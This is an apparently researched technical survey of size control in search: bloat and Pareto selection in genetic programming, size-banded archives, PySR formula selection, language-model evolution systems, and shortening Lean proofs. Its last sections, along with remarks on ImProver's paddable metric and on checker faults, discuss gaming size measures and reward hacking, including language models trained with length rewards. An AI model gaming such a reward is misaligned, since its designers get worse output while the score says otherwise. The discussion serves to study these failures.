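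Bleuler and colleagues conclude that keeping many small, wrong programs probably helps to find correct ones by making the population more varied. Another explanation is that the small programs are building blocks, which crossover assembles into a full solution, but three tests did not support this. First, the method did very well on parity, where a program that solves the problem for fewer inputs scores the same as a constant, so selection can't favour it as a building block. Second, on three other problems, crossover almost never produced a child much better than its parent. Third, switching crossover off on seven-bit parity hurt Pareto selection no more than it hurt the constant penalty. This is an argument by elimination, and the third test had only ten runs per setting, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

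### Populations full of one-node programs

Pareto selection can cause the opposite problem to bloat, in which programs become too small to solve the task. Badran and Rockett (2010), in *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*, ranked populations of 100 programs by dominance alone and created new programs by crossover without mutation. On six-bit parity, the population collapsed to one-node programs in every run, within about ten generations for one of the two crossover operators they tried.

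The collapse begins when crossover swaps one entire parent for a single leaf of the other, which leaves one child with one node. No program is smaller, so only another one-node program with a lower error can dominate it. Pareto selection therefore ranks the child near the top and often makes it a parent, whereas selection on score alone would discard it. Two one-node parents can only produce more one-node children.

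Edwin de Jong and Jordan Pollack had already reported the same collapse and concluded that Pareto selection needs an explicit mechanism to keep the population varied. Badran and Rockett noticed that the successful experiments behind this conclusion had added both such a mechanism and mutation. When they added mutation alone, no population collapsed in any of the eight combinations of algorithm, crossover operator and mutation operator that they tried. They got the same result on four classification data sets.

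However, they mutated every child, which is far more mutation than usual. At mutation probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, populations still partially collapsed. The protection came from mutations at the root, which replace the whole tree. Any mutation of a one-node child hits the root and makes the child larger. When the researchers allowed mutation everywhere except the root, the collapse returned.

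A minimum size doesn't solve the problem. When Badran and Rockett rejected all children below a chosen depth and used no mutation, every population ended up with only programs of exactly that depth.

Even SPEA2, a later version of SPEA designed to spread programs along the front, gave only partial protection. Without mutation, one-node programs made up between 48% and 55% of its archive, and an archive of 100 typically held only about five different programs. Badran and Rockett's explanation is that SPEA2 starts to remove crowded programs only when its archive is full, and by then it is full of duplicates. Another likely reason is that SPEA2 uses strict dominance to calculate strength, so identical copies don't worsen each other's fitness as they do in Bleuler's variant, which avoided collapse with only a 10% chance of mutation.

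A language model doesn't cut trees at random, so it won't keep producing one-node programs by accident. But the shortest program that runs, such as a function that always returns zero, still stays on the front throughout the search. If the search picks parents evenly from the front, it will keep using model calls to try to improve that program. The waste is probably modest if the front has twenty programs but serious if it has three.

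### Ways to keep useful programs in the population

de Jong, Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods*, made diversity a third objective beside size and error, and selected only non-dominated programs. They measured a program's diversity as its average distance from the rest of the population, using a formula that compares two trees. A one-node program among many copies of itself has an average distance close to zero. A program with a different structure scores higher on diversity, so it survives even if it is larger and no more accurate.

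De Jong and colleagues found what they believe are the smallest possible solutions to parity with three, four and five inputs, although the populations remained extremely small. They judged efficiency against published results for ordinary genetic programming, which is weaker evidence than running both methods under the same conditions. The method also lets a large, inaccurate program stay on the front just because it differs from all the others. It also needs a measure of distance between programs, and Badran and Rockett point out that the many such measures for trees are slow to compute.

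A simpler remedy, from another of the 2001 methods, is to set a floor on the size objective, so that every program below a chosen size counts as having that size. With a floor of 10 nodes, the 3-node and 7-node programs both count as 10, so the 7-node program now dominates the 3-node one. Programs below the floor are still allowed, but only their error distinguishes them from one another. As with a hard size limit, the designer needs some idea of how small a useful program can be.

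In *Alternative Bloat Control Methods*, Panait and Luke instead bias selection towards score. Their biased multi-objective method sorts the population into layers. Layer 1 is the front, layer 2 is the front of the programs left after removing layer 1, and so on. In the example, the 22-node program is alone in layer 2. To choose between two programs, the method sometimes compares their scores first and breaks ties by layer, and sometimes does the reverse.

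The 41-node program beats the 3-node one in both cases, because they share a layer and the 41-node program has lower error. The 3-node program can beat the 22-node one only when the comparison puts the layer first. Tiny programs therefore do well against dominated programs but badly against the rest of the front, which removes much of the advantage that leads to collapse.

A setting from 1 to 2 controls the mixture, where 1 always puts the layer first and 2 always puts the score first. Panait and Luke looked for values that made trees significantly smaller than a depth limit alone did, without significantly worsening the best score.

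| Problem | Settings that met both conditions |
|---|---|
| Artificial ant | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| 11-bit multiplexer | 1.9 and 2.0 |
| Five-bit parity | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| Symbolic regression | 1.5, 1.8 and 1.9 |

A setting of 1.9 worked on all four problems, while always putting the layer first worked on none. A setting of 2.0, which uses the layer only to break ties in score, worked on three. The extra pressure at 1.9 changed the outcome only on symbolic regression, where scores are continuous and rarely tie. When scores tie often, the tie-breaking methods already provide most of the benefit and are simpler to build.

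### Choosing one program from the front

At the end of the run, the designer usually needs a single program. The front rules out the 22-node program but leaves both the 7-node program, with an error of 0.12, and the 41-node program, with an error of 0.02. To choose between them, the designer needs an exchange rate between size and error, which the penalty coefficient provided. Setting the rate after the search lets the designer look at actual programs first and change the rate without running the search again.

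PySR, an open-source library for symbolic regression, automates this step. Miles Cranmer (2023) describes the library in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. It keeps the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, which is by default the number of nodes. It then scores each formula on the front by the fall in the logarithm of its error per unit of added size:

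$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\ln e_{i-1} - \ln e_i}{\ell_i - \ell_{i-1}}$$

where $e$ is the error, $\ell$ is the size and $i-1$ is the next smaller formula on the front. If the four programs on the front were formulas with these errors, the scores would be:

| Step in size | Change in error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 0.40 to 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 15 | 0.12 to 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 15 to 41 | 0.10 to 0.02 | 0.06 |

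The rule selects the candidate with 7 nodes. Because it uses the logarithm of the error, it scores added nodes by the proportion of the remaining error they remove. Each of the 4 nodes added in the first step removes about 26%, while each of the 26 added in the last step removes about 6%. Multiplying every error by 100 changes none of the scores, and changing the unit of size changes them all by the same factor, so neither affects the choice.

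A formula's score depends on its neighbours. If the search had missed the 7-node formula, the 15-node one would come directly after the 3-node one, and its score would rise from 0.02 to 0.12, enough to win. A formula with zero error has an infinite score, so an exact fit wins whatever its size. That is often right for data without noise, but it can reward memorisation when the data set is small.

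In version 1 of PySR, the default setting, `best`, discards every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the list, then picks the one with the highest score from the rest. Here the lowest error is 0.02, so the cut-off is 0.03 and only the 41-node formula remains. Users who want the 7-node formula have to select `score`, which has no cut-off.

The cut-off is therefore another exchange rate. At any factor below 6, the rule picks the 41-node formula. At 6, the 7-node formula passes the cut-off, and the rule picks it because of its high score. The rule never picks the 15-node formula, although the search kept it and a reader might well prefer it. The default suits a scientist who expects an accurate law to exist and wants the simplest version of it. Someone who mainly wants a readable formula would do better to look through the whole list.

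### Several scores in language-model search

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, accepts any number of scores. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe an evaluation function that returns a dictionary of named scores, all of which the search tries to maximize. A designer could include negative program length among them. The paper doesn't specify how the search weighs the scores against each other, so it is unclear whether a slightly shorter program could make up for worse performance.

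Novikov and colleagues report that using several scores often improves results even when only one of them matters. They suggest that programs that score well on different measures tend to have different structures, and that the language model generates more varied programs when its prompt includes such examples. This resembles Bleuler's conclusion about diversity, although here the variety comes from the prompt.

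They give simplicity as their example of a quality that is hard to write into an evaluation function. They propose asking a separate language model to grade it, then either adding the grade to the dictionary or discarding programs that don't meet a standard. A model can detect misleading names or tangled logic, which a node count doesn't measure. But its grades have no natural unit, and it may grade the same program differently a second time, so a designer should probably have each program graded more than once before treating a small difference as real.

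The paper's ablations remove the evolutionary search, the context in the prompt, the evolution of the prompts, the freedom to change the whole file, and the larger language model. None of them removes the additional scores or the model's grade for simplicity, so they don't test the effect of either.

In *Multi-objective Evolution of Heuristic Using Large Language Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used dominance directly to search for bin packing and travelling salesperson heuristics, with solution quality and running time as the objectives. They argue that standard multi-objective methods work poorly in this setting, so their selection rule combines dominance with a measure of how much the code of two programs differs, which resembles de Jong's third objective. They report heuristics of competitive or better quality that were up to ten times as efficient. The result supports Pareto selection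 for language-model search in general, but it provides no evidence on length or readability because the second objective is running time.

### Archives with a place for each size

Several language-model systems divide programs into bands by complexity and keep the best-scoring program in each band, which preserves programs of different sizes without using dominance. The general design is called MAP-Elites. Most versions also divide programs by at least one other feature, which turns the bands into a grid of cells.

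With bands of ten nodes, the five example programs would fill an archive like this:

| Band | Program kept | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 7 nodes | 0.12 |
| 11–20 | 15 nodes | 0.10 |
| 21–30 | 22 nodes | 0.10 |
| 31–40 | empty | |
| 41–50 | 41 nodes | 0.02 |

The archive differs from the Pareto front in two places. It keeps the 22-node program, although the 15-node one dominates it, because the two are in different bands. It drops the 3-node program, which is on the front, because the 7-node one in the same band has a lower error. Tiny programs can't fill the archive, since they have only one place in it.

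The archive protects short programs by limiting which programs they compete with. However accurate the 41-node program becomes, it can't displace the 7-node one. A search that ranked all five programs together by error and kept only the best two would discard the 7-node program. Because the archive keeps it, the model can still receive it as a parent and may find an improvement that no descendant of the 41-node program would lead to.

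This arrangement does not reward shortness, however. A 10-node program with an error of 0.119 would replace the 7-node one, since only error counts within a band. If the search returns the program with the best score, it returns the one with 41 nodes. The rule for choosing parents also affects how often the model is given the short program. If the search picks an occupied band at random, the shortest band supplies a quarter of the parents. If it strongly favours high scores, the short program stays in the archive but is rarely given to the model.

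OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, has two default features, code length in characters and how much a program differs from a reference set. By default, it divides each feature into ten bands scaled to the lowest and highest values seen so far. If programs range from 1,000 to 11,000 characters, each band covers 1,000 characters. One program of 101,000 characters would widen the bands to 10,000, and nearly all the earlier programs would then belong in the same band. To protect short programs in the archive, a designer can cap the length or set the boundaries by hand.

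Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, used OpenEvolve to search for programs that shorten prompts by linguistic rules, such as dropping function words. They ran six islands, each with its own 48-cell grid that sorts programs by the complexity of their code and by how much they shorten the text. To test a program, a language model answers questions once from the shortened text and once from another model's reconstruction of the original. The program's score is the lower of the two accuracies, with no adjustment for code size.

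In each cell, a new program replaces the old one only if its score is higher, so an equally accurate but simpler program is rejected. Adding a tie-breaker on size would fix this without changing anything else. Complexity also plays no part in the final choice, which is the best-performing program among those that meet the target for shortening text. The simpler programs in the archive can therefore influence the result only as parents or examples in prompts.

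Whether they did so is unknown, because Ma and colleagues tested only one configuration. They acknowledge that AlphaEvolve's ablations support evolving a population in general but don't validate the particular grid they used. A direct test would remove code complexity from the grid, keep the number of cells the same, and compare the accuracy and length of the final programs. Finding their four final programs took about 26 hours and cost about $50, so repeating each version several times would be affordable.

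PySR's list of formulas is a similar archive, with a separate band for every size. PySR also makes a formula less likely to win a tournament if its size has recently been common in the population. This spreads the search across sizes, so short formulas keep producing descendants as well as keeping their places in the list. The adjustment favours less common sizes rather than short formulas as such, so if the population fills with 5-node formulas, it favours longer ones.

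## Shortening formal proofs

Length penalties, Pareto fronts and archives are for candidates that differ in both score and size. Valid proofs of a theorem all have the same score, so once a search has found one, a separate stage can look for others and compare them on size alone, without having to choose how to weigh size against score.

For a theorem $s$, Gu and colleagues write the task as finding

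$$p^* = \arg\min_{x \text{ proves } s} L(x)$$

where $L$ is any size measure that a computer can calculate and that always gives the same value for the same proof. The original proof remains available throughout, so a failed rewrite costs only computing time. The methods below look for a shorter proof without showing that it is the shortest.

Comparing proofs by size is reliable only if the software that checks them is reliable. An invalid proof that exploits a fault in the checker could be very short, and a rule that picks the shortest accepted proof would then select it. *NanoProof* (2026), which describes an open prover that builds proofs one tactic at a time, reports invalid proofs that an interface to Lean accepted as valid. Its developers export every finished proof as standalone Lean code and check it again.

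### A charge for every step during the search

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, favors shorter proofs earlier, while it is still looking for a proof. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for the results of its own attempts. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of −1 for every tactic. The return from any point in a proof is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, so a point 12 tactics from the end has a return of −12.

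A neural network learns to predict this return, and the search uses the prediction to decide where to look next. If $V$ is the estimated return, the search gives the tactic under consideration a value of

$$Q = \gamma^{-V-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, an estimate of one remaining step gives a value of 1, and an estimate of 50 gives about 0.61. The search adds a bonus for tactics it has rarely tried, so it doesn't abandon the longer routes altogether.

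When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals that all need a proof, the return is the minimum over the subgoals, which is the return of the longest branch. Suppose one split leaves two branches of 6 tactics each, and another leaves branches of 9 and 1. The first needs 12 tactics in total and the second 10, but their returns are −6 and −9, so AlphaProof favours the longer proof. Hubert and colleagues considered summing the returns instead, which would have minimised the total number of tactics. They chose the minimum because it encourages the system to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

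The step cost is therefore mainly a guide to finding proofs. The search stops at the first proof it finds, even if a shorter one is a few steps away. Every tactic also has the same step cost, however much automation it runs. A tactic's text matters only when several tactics lead to the same proof state. The search then keeps the one with the lowest combined cost in string length and running time, a tie-breaker on size like those in genetic programming. The benchmark results in the paper are solve rates, so they don't show how much shorter the step cost makes the proofs.

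### Deleting steps that do nothing

The simplest way to shorten a finished proof is to delete the parts it doesn't need. *ProofOptimizer* begins with a linter that finds tactics that leave the proof state unchanged. Gu and colleagues tested it on proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, a language-model prover, using 194 proofs of miniF2F problems and 75 from PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. Removing these tactics shortened the proofs by less than a tenth on average, from 334 to 302 tokens on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 1,359 on PutnamBench.

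An unnecessary intermediate claim is harder to detect, because stating it does change the proof state by adding a new fact. *AXLE* (2026) describes a set of cloud tools for Lean, including a simplifier that also deletes claims that nothing later refers to. Deleting one claim can leave another unused, so the tool repeats its passes until nothing changes. For example, if claim A is used only in the proof of claim B, and nothing uses B, the first pass removes B and the second removes A. The tool undoes any pass that breaks the proof.

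NanoProof also prunes redundant tactics from the final proof, to make it more readable, and from the proofs it collects as training data. In one representative training run, pruning simplified 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic, counting any that became even slightly simpler.

Deleting steps takes little compute and is predictable, but it keeps the original argument. To replace a long argument with a different one, the system has to write new steps.

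### Prompting a general model

In *ImProver*, Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues (2025) used the general language model GPT-4o to rewrite existing Lean proofs. They were partly responding to AlphaProof, whose proofs they describe as arcane in structure and syntax. Their system accepts any metric that a program can calculate, and they defined four.

The length metric counts tactics. The declarative metric, used as a stand-in for readability, is the share of tactics that explicitly state an intermediate claim. A mixed metric subtracts 1 point for every tactic and adds 5 for each one that states a claim, so a tactic that states a claim has a net score of 4, enough to offset four other tactics that don't. The completion metric counts errors, so the same system works as a prover if it starts from an empty proof.

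The mixed metric is easy to exploit. Padding a proof with an unused claim that takes one tactic to prove adds 5 points and subtracts 2, for a net gain of 3. Ahuja and colleagues warn about this kind of padding and show the model human-written examples of what each metric is meant to capture, so that it isn't guided by the score alone.

For each proof, the system works as follows:

1. It inserts Lean's current goals and known facts into the proof as comments, so that the model can see what remains to be done at each step.
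2. It adds ten examples of similar rewrites, along with relevant passages from a Lean handbook and from mathlib.
3. It asks for three rewrites, keeps the best, and passes that rewrite and any error messages to the next round.
4. After five rounds, it returns the best valid proof, which may be the original.

The system ranks valid rewrites above invalid ones. It compares valid rewrites on the metric and invalid ones on their number of errors. The error count measures partial progress, which a yes-or-no verdict can't do.

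The table shows the average reduction in the number of tactics, counting a failure as zero.

| Source of proofs | GPT-4o alone | ImProver | Proofs ImProver improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook | 6.3% | 30.5% | 50% |
| Competition problems | 2.8% | 18.9% | 35% |
| Mathlib | 0% | 6.2% | 12% |
| All | 3.7% | 21.0% | 35% |

When ImProver shortened a proof, it removed about 55% of the tactics on average, regardless of the source. The differences in the table therefore come mostly from how often it found a valid shorter proof. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the low figure for mathlib to the difficulty of its theorems. Mathlib's proofs may also have less to remove, because its maintainers ask contributors to revise proofs before accepting them.

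Much of the advantage over plain GPT-4o comes from making more attempts. In tests on some of the textbook proofs, GPT-4o alone shortened them by an average of 7%. Adding the comments, a structured output format and the examples raised this only to 9%. Taking the best of 15 rewrites raised it to 24%, and organising the 15 into rounds of refinement, with the retrieved passages, raised it to 35%.

### Training a model to shorten proofs

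Prompting works less well on the long proofs written by provers trained with reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 32 attempts at each PutnamBench proof. This shortened the proofs by 18% on average, including the 7% that the linter had already achieved. Adding ImProver-style comments about the proof state didn't help.

They therefore trained a model for the task. This usually requires pairs of long and short proofs, and there was no suitable collection, so they first generated a large set of long proofs:

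1. They collected mathematics problems with written solutions and filtered out simple computations.
2. They trained a model to turn each solution into a Lean outline, usually of 2 to 10 steps, with gaps in place of the details.
3. They turned each gap into a separate theorem, which gave 518,000 theorems. A fixed list of automatic tactics could prove 41% of these, and discarding them left 307,000.
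4. They ran Goedel-Prover-V2 up to four times on each remaining theorem, and it proved 145,000.

The short versions come from the model itself, a 7-billion-parameter language model that already had general training in Lean. In expert iteration, the first of two training methods, the model generates four rewrites of each proof, and Lean checks them. The shortest valid rewrite becomes a training example if it is at most 80% as long as the proof it replaces. The researchers then train the model on these examples and repeat the process with the shortened proofs, for three rounds in all.

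Suppose a proof has 100 tokens and its four rewrites have 95, 85, 78 and 60, but the 60-token rewrite is invalid. The pair (100, 78) becomes a training example because 78 is less than 80% of 100. If the best valid rewrite had 85 tokens, the pair would not qualify. The 80% rule keeps the model from learning to make trivial edits. If the next round finds a valid proof with 60 tokens, the pair (78, 60) qualifies too, since 60 is 77% of 78. The researchers also add (100, 60), which teaches the model to make the whole reduction in one step.

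The second method is reinforcement learning, which starts from the model after two rounds of expert iteration. If $x$ is the original proof and $y$ is the rewrite, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{|x|-|y|}{|x|}$$

when $y$ is valid and no longer than $x$, and zero otherwise. A valid rewrite that reduces 100 tokens to 40 therefore earns 0.6. The first public version of the paper by Gu and colleagues prints the numerator as $|y|-|x|$, while the version for the ICLR 2026 conference has the order shown here.

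The earlier formula reverses the sign of the reward, so using it would train the model to produce invalid proofs. The model makes eight attempts to shorten each proof, and training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average of the eight. Suppose one attempt reduces a 100-token proof to 40 tokens, another reduces it to 80, and the other six are invalid. With the correct formula, the rewards are 0.6, 0.2 and six zeros, with an average of 0.1, so training reinforces the two successes. With the reversed formula, the successes earn −0.6 and −0.2 and the average is −0.1, so training reinforces the six invalid attempts.

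### One attempt or many

The table shows the average percentage by which each method shortened a proof after the linter had run.

| Method | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
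| Reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

Reinforcement learning is clearly better than expert iteration with a single attempt. With 32 attempts, expert iteration is better on PutnamBench, and the two are about equal on miniF2F. On miniF2F, expert iteration shortens proofs by a larger percentage on average, but the average lengths are almost identical, at 153 and 152 tokens.

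The reversal makes sense because the reward depends on one attempt at a time. Suppose one model always shortens a proof by 30%, while another shortens it by 70% in one attempt out of ten and otherwise fails. The first gets an average reward of 0.30 and the second only 0.07, so reinforcement learning favours the first. But with 32 attempts, the second model has a 97% chance of at least one success, and its best attempt shortens the proof by 68% on average. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's attempts more alike, which makes extra attempts less useful.

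For the last row of the table, the researchers trained the model on the same proofs they tested it on. This is a legitimate way to shorten a particular set of proofs, because Lean checks every rewrite and nobody has to supply a short proof for the training. A user would have to repeat the training for each new set, though, and the model gains almost nothing from further attempts.

General models have improved a lot since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison no longer shows whether special training beats prompting. The table is better evidence of how the training methods compare with each other.

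### Shortening the same proof repeatedly

The best results came from applying the expert-iteration model repeatedly. In each round, the model makes many attempts to shorten the current proof, and the shortest valid result becomes the starting point for the next round. Gu and colleagues used 64 attempts in each of the first six rounds and 1,024 in each of the last two, or 2,432 per proof in total. They also made the model's output more random in the last two rounds to get more varied rewrites.

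| Stage | Average tokens, miniF2F | Average tokens, PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 334 | 1,468 |
| After the linter | 302 | 1,359 |
| After round 1 | 144 | 1,123 |
| After round 6 | 104 | 969 |
| After round 8 | 75 | 811 |

The first round achieves most of the reduction on miniF2F. After that, each round helps less until the number of attempts increases.

The paper's headline reductions, about 87% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench, are averages of each proof's percentage reduction. Total proof text fell by less, about 78% and 45%, because short proofs shrank by a larger fraction than long ones. Long proofs have more to remove, but a rewrite of a long proof is more likely to contain a mistake. In one test of the model, 63% of rewrites were valid on miniF2F and only 27% on PutnamBench.

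Working in rounds is slightly better than making all the attempts at once. On miniF2F, two rounds of 64 attempts shortened proofs to an average of 125 tokens, compared with 130 for a single batch of 128. The method keeps only the shortest proof, so it can discard a slightly longer one that would have led to a better result later. Keeping several proofs would reduce that risk but leave fewer attempts for each.

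Gu and colleagues also tried to repair invalid rewrites by giving them to Goedel-Prover-V2 along with Lean's error messages. On miniF2F, the prover repaired 62% of them. But even after the linter had cleaned up the repaired proofs, fewer than 5% were shorter than the best proof the shortening model had already found. Many were longer than the original, probably because the prover had learned to write correct proofs, not short ones. Making more attempts with the shortening model worked better than repairing failed ones.

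### Olympiad proofs and the limits of local rewriting

The hardest test used Seed-Prover's proofs of four problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the 4,357-line proof of Problem 1. These proofs are too long to rewrite in one piece, but Seed-Prover had already divided each into 14 to 88 smaller theorems. The researchers shortened each theorem's proof on its own and then recombined them. A separate verification tool confirmed that the final proofs still established the original statements.

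| Problem | Original tokens | Shortened tokens | Reduction | Speed-up in checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 44% | 1.02× |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 52% | 1.02× |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50% | 1.25× |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 54% | 1.81× |

Shortening took about 3,000 hours on H100 graphics processors per problem, with 15 to 20 rounds and up to 4,096 attempts per round, though the number of attempts varied between problems. Gu and colleagues present the results as a demonstration, not a controlled study. If the character count fell in proportion to the token count, the shortened proof of Problem 1 is still about nine times as long as its informal counterpart, down from 16 times.

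One reason may be that the method keeps the statement of every smaller theorem. It can't merge two similar theorems, remove one that a better plan wouldn't need, or introduce a new one to replace a repeated argument. The size measure also excludes the statements, so it doesn't penalize long or redundant ones.

Other work changes the structure of proofs. Aryal lists a project by Fu and colleagues that reorganises machine-written proofs into reusable lemmas, and older research in logic that compresses a proof by finding missing intermediate claims. Aryal also mentions LeanPolish, a 2026 project that instead provides tens of thousands of small, verified edits that shorten Lean proofs. Such a collection could help train models like *ProofOptimizer*'s, which had to generate their own examples.

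### Short proofs that take longer to check

Most of the shortened proofs were also faster to check. Gu and colleagues timed each proof before and after repeated shortening, leaving out the time Lean takes to load its libraries. Checking was more than 10% faster for 114 of the 194 miniF2F proofs and 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs, and more than 50% faster for 56 of the miniF2F proofs and 22 of the PutnamBench proofs. Proofs that had been slow to check tended to speed up the most.

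The gains came largely from removing unnecessary work. The original proof of one inequality called a tactic for nonlinear arithmetic with a long list of hints, which Lean had to consider in combination. The shortened proof made the same call with fewer hints, and the time fell from 5.6 seconds to 1.2. In another case, the original proof tried every whole number from −448 to −1. A single call to `omega`, which handles integer arithmetic, proved the theorem in 0.5 seconds instead of 2.5. Goedel-Prover-V2 had not found that one-word proof in 64 attempts.

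But some proofs became much slower, usually because a short brute-force tactic had replaced a longer and more efficient argument. One theorem is about a sequence in which each term is 1 more than the last. The original proof works out a general formula for the terms and uses it to calculate two long sums. The shortened proof expands the sums term by term and leaves the arithmetic to automation. It is only two lines long, but it takes 10.8 seconds instead of 0.9.

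Another theorem states that if two positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$ have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, then $m+n$ is at least 72. Both proofs assume that the sum is smaller, so that each number is at most 71, and then look for a contradiction. The original first uses a quick test to rule out 69 of the 71 values of $m$, which leaves only 2 × 71, or 142, pairs to try. The shortened proof omits the test and tries all 71 × 71, or 5,041, pairs. Removing the test shortened the text but increased the time from 4.9 seconds to 74.6.

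The researchers then repeated the eight rounds with the same model but kept the valid proof with the fewest heartbeats, Lean's count of the work it does. They chose heartbeats over seconds because they could measure heartbeats efficiently while running many checks in parallel.

| Result | Selecting for length | Selecting for heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F proofs more than 10% faster | 114 of 194 | 138 of 194 |
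| miniF2F proofs more than 50% faster | 56 of 194 | 81 of 194 |
| Average tokens, miniF2F | 75 | 96 |
| Average tokens, PutnamBench | 811 | 904 |

None of the miniF2F proofs became noticeably slower, as expected, because the selection rule keeps the original proof unless a rewrite uses fewer heartbeats. The proofs were somewhat longer than before but still much shorter than the originals, since shorter proofs generally use fewer heartbeats. The model had learned to reduce length, so one trained to reduce heartbeats might do better still.

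Shortening a proof can leave the work of running it almost unchanged. On miniF2F, the linter removed 9% of the average proof's tokens but reduced its heartbeats, Lean's measure of computation, by only 0.2%. The linter removes tactics that change nothing, and these evidently take Lean very little work to run.

Gu and colleagues suggest optimising a combination of length and heartbeats in future. A weighted sum would bring back the problem of choosing a coefficient, this time to weigh tokens against heartbeats. A simpler rule would avoid this by picking the shortest valid proof that uses no more heartbeats than the original. That rule would also have prevented the worst slowdowns.

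### Learning from shortened proofs

Gu and colleagues found a gain of about 2% on miniF2F from training on shortened proofs, but this result is preliminary. Their two training sets covered the same theorems, with proofs averaging 147 tokens in the original set and 85 in the shortened one. The miniF2F test set has 244 problems, so a 2% gain is at most about five problems. With one training run on each set, different random choices during training could plausibly produce a gap of that size.

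Training error also spiked occasionally in the run on the original proofs, and the researchers suspect a few extremely long proofs caused this. Lowering the learning rate reduced the spikes but didn't improve the model's accuracy, so the spikes probably don't explain the gap.

Whether people learn more from the shortened proofs is a separate matter. Gu and colleagues measured length, checking time and usefulness for training, but they didn't test whether readers find the new proofs easier to follow. One of their examples suggests that the answer depends on the reader. The theorem gives three linear equations in $a$, $b$ and $c$ and asks for a proof that $abc = -56$. The original takes 214 tokens. It shows that $b = a + 6$ and $c = a + 11$, works out all three values, and multiplies them. The shortened proof takes 11 tokens:

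```lean
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The shortened proof finds $a$, substitutes its value, and leaves the rest to an automatic tactic. A library maintainer would probably prefer this version, but a student would want to see that $b$ is 2 and $c$ is 7, which it omits. The original would also score higher on ImProver's declarative metric, since 11 of its 29 tactics state an intermediate claim, compared with 1 of the 4 in the shortened proof.

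## Checking whether the size measure is being gamed

Gaming a size measure means reducing the measured size without improving what the designer wanted small output for, or while making it worse. This can happen unintentionally, because a search that favours smaller candidates favours any reduction in size, including worthless ones.

### Trade-offs, poor measures and gaming

When a program shrinks from 60 lines to 40 and gets worse in some other way, the designer may have accepted that trade-off in advance. If the coefficient makes 20 lines worth two tests, and the shorter program passes 90 tests instead of 92, the search made a trade that the score allows. A designer who dislikes the result should change the coefficient.

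The measure may also have been wrong before any search was run. For example, someone who wants readable programs but counts every character, including comments, will rank a program without comments above the same program with helpful ones.

A gamed measure starts out reasonable. For example, among programs with an ordinary layout, fewer lines usually mean less to read. But once the search favors programs with fewer lines, those with three statements on each line start to score better, and line count stops tracking how much there is to read.

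The designer can tell a poor measure from a gamed one by looking at programs from runs with no pressure on size. If the smaller programs are no better in the way the designer cares about, the measure needs replacing. If they are better, but the link between size and quality weakens as the pressure rises, the search has probably found a loophole, and the remedy is to close it or reduce the pressure.

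### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made a similar idea precise for reinforcement learning. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each situation, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average. Let $J_1$ use the true reward and $J_2$ the proxy. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

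$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of options in the wrong order. In one example, a robot can clean three rooms that are equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms strictly above a better one.

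The definition of hacking requires the true reward to fall. A search that lowers the character count without changing how easy a program is to read games the measure in the broader sense used here, but it isn't hacking under that definition.

Their main theorem assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that there is more than one action, and that every situation is reachable. It also assumes that the policy set contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that one. Under these assumptions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy in the set the same value, they rank the policies in the set in the same order.

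The theorem holds because a policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation. As a simplified example, suppose the true value is brevity plus clarity and the proxy is brevity alone. A change that adds 1 to brevity and subtracts 2 from clarity raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true value by 1. From any point in an open set, a small enough step in any direction, including that one, stays inside the set. The only proxies with no such direction are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does, or that rank them all equal. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

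A language model trained with a length reward fits this description if its output has a maximum length. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Unless the reward ranks every possible policy exactly as the designer would, some change of policy raises the reward and makes the output worse. Counting tokens more carefully doesn't change this. Strictly, though, the theorem covers the space of all policies, and a particular network can represent only some of them.

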